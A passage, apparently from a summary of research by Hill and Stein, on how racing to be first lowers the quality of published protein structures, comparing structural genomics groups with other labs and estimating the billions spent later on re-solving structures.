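To test whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein look at structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about being first. About 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other groups'. Quality fell less steeply with importance in the structural genomics groups than in other groups, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields also said that they would work faster and run fewer checks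 on a project they believed to be highly competitive.

Faster completion does not show whether scientists put in less effort. A team can save two months by skipping checks or by working every weekend, and the archive records dates but not hours worked. The lower quality and the survey answers suggest that teams skipped checks, but they could easily have worked longer hours too. A race may lead scientists to put too much effort into being first and too little into doing the work well.

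The structural genomics groups also give Hill and Stein a stand-in for the planner, which field studies usually lack. The stand-in is imperfect because these groups choose proteins partly to cover the range of possible shapes, and a planner who wanted an important structure quickly might accept a rougher version than they would. The quality gap between these groups and other scientists could therefore overstate how much racing lowers quality.

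Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but a better structure nearly always requires a new experiment, at about \$120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between \$2.3 billion and \$6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that racing had left at low quality. Allowing for more uncertainty about the cost of an experiment widens the range to between \$1.5 billion and \$8.8 billion. A planner would weigh this cost against the value of having the most important structures two months sooner, which could be considerable for a protein needed to design a drug or a vaccine.
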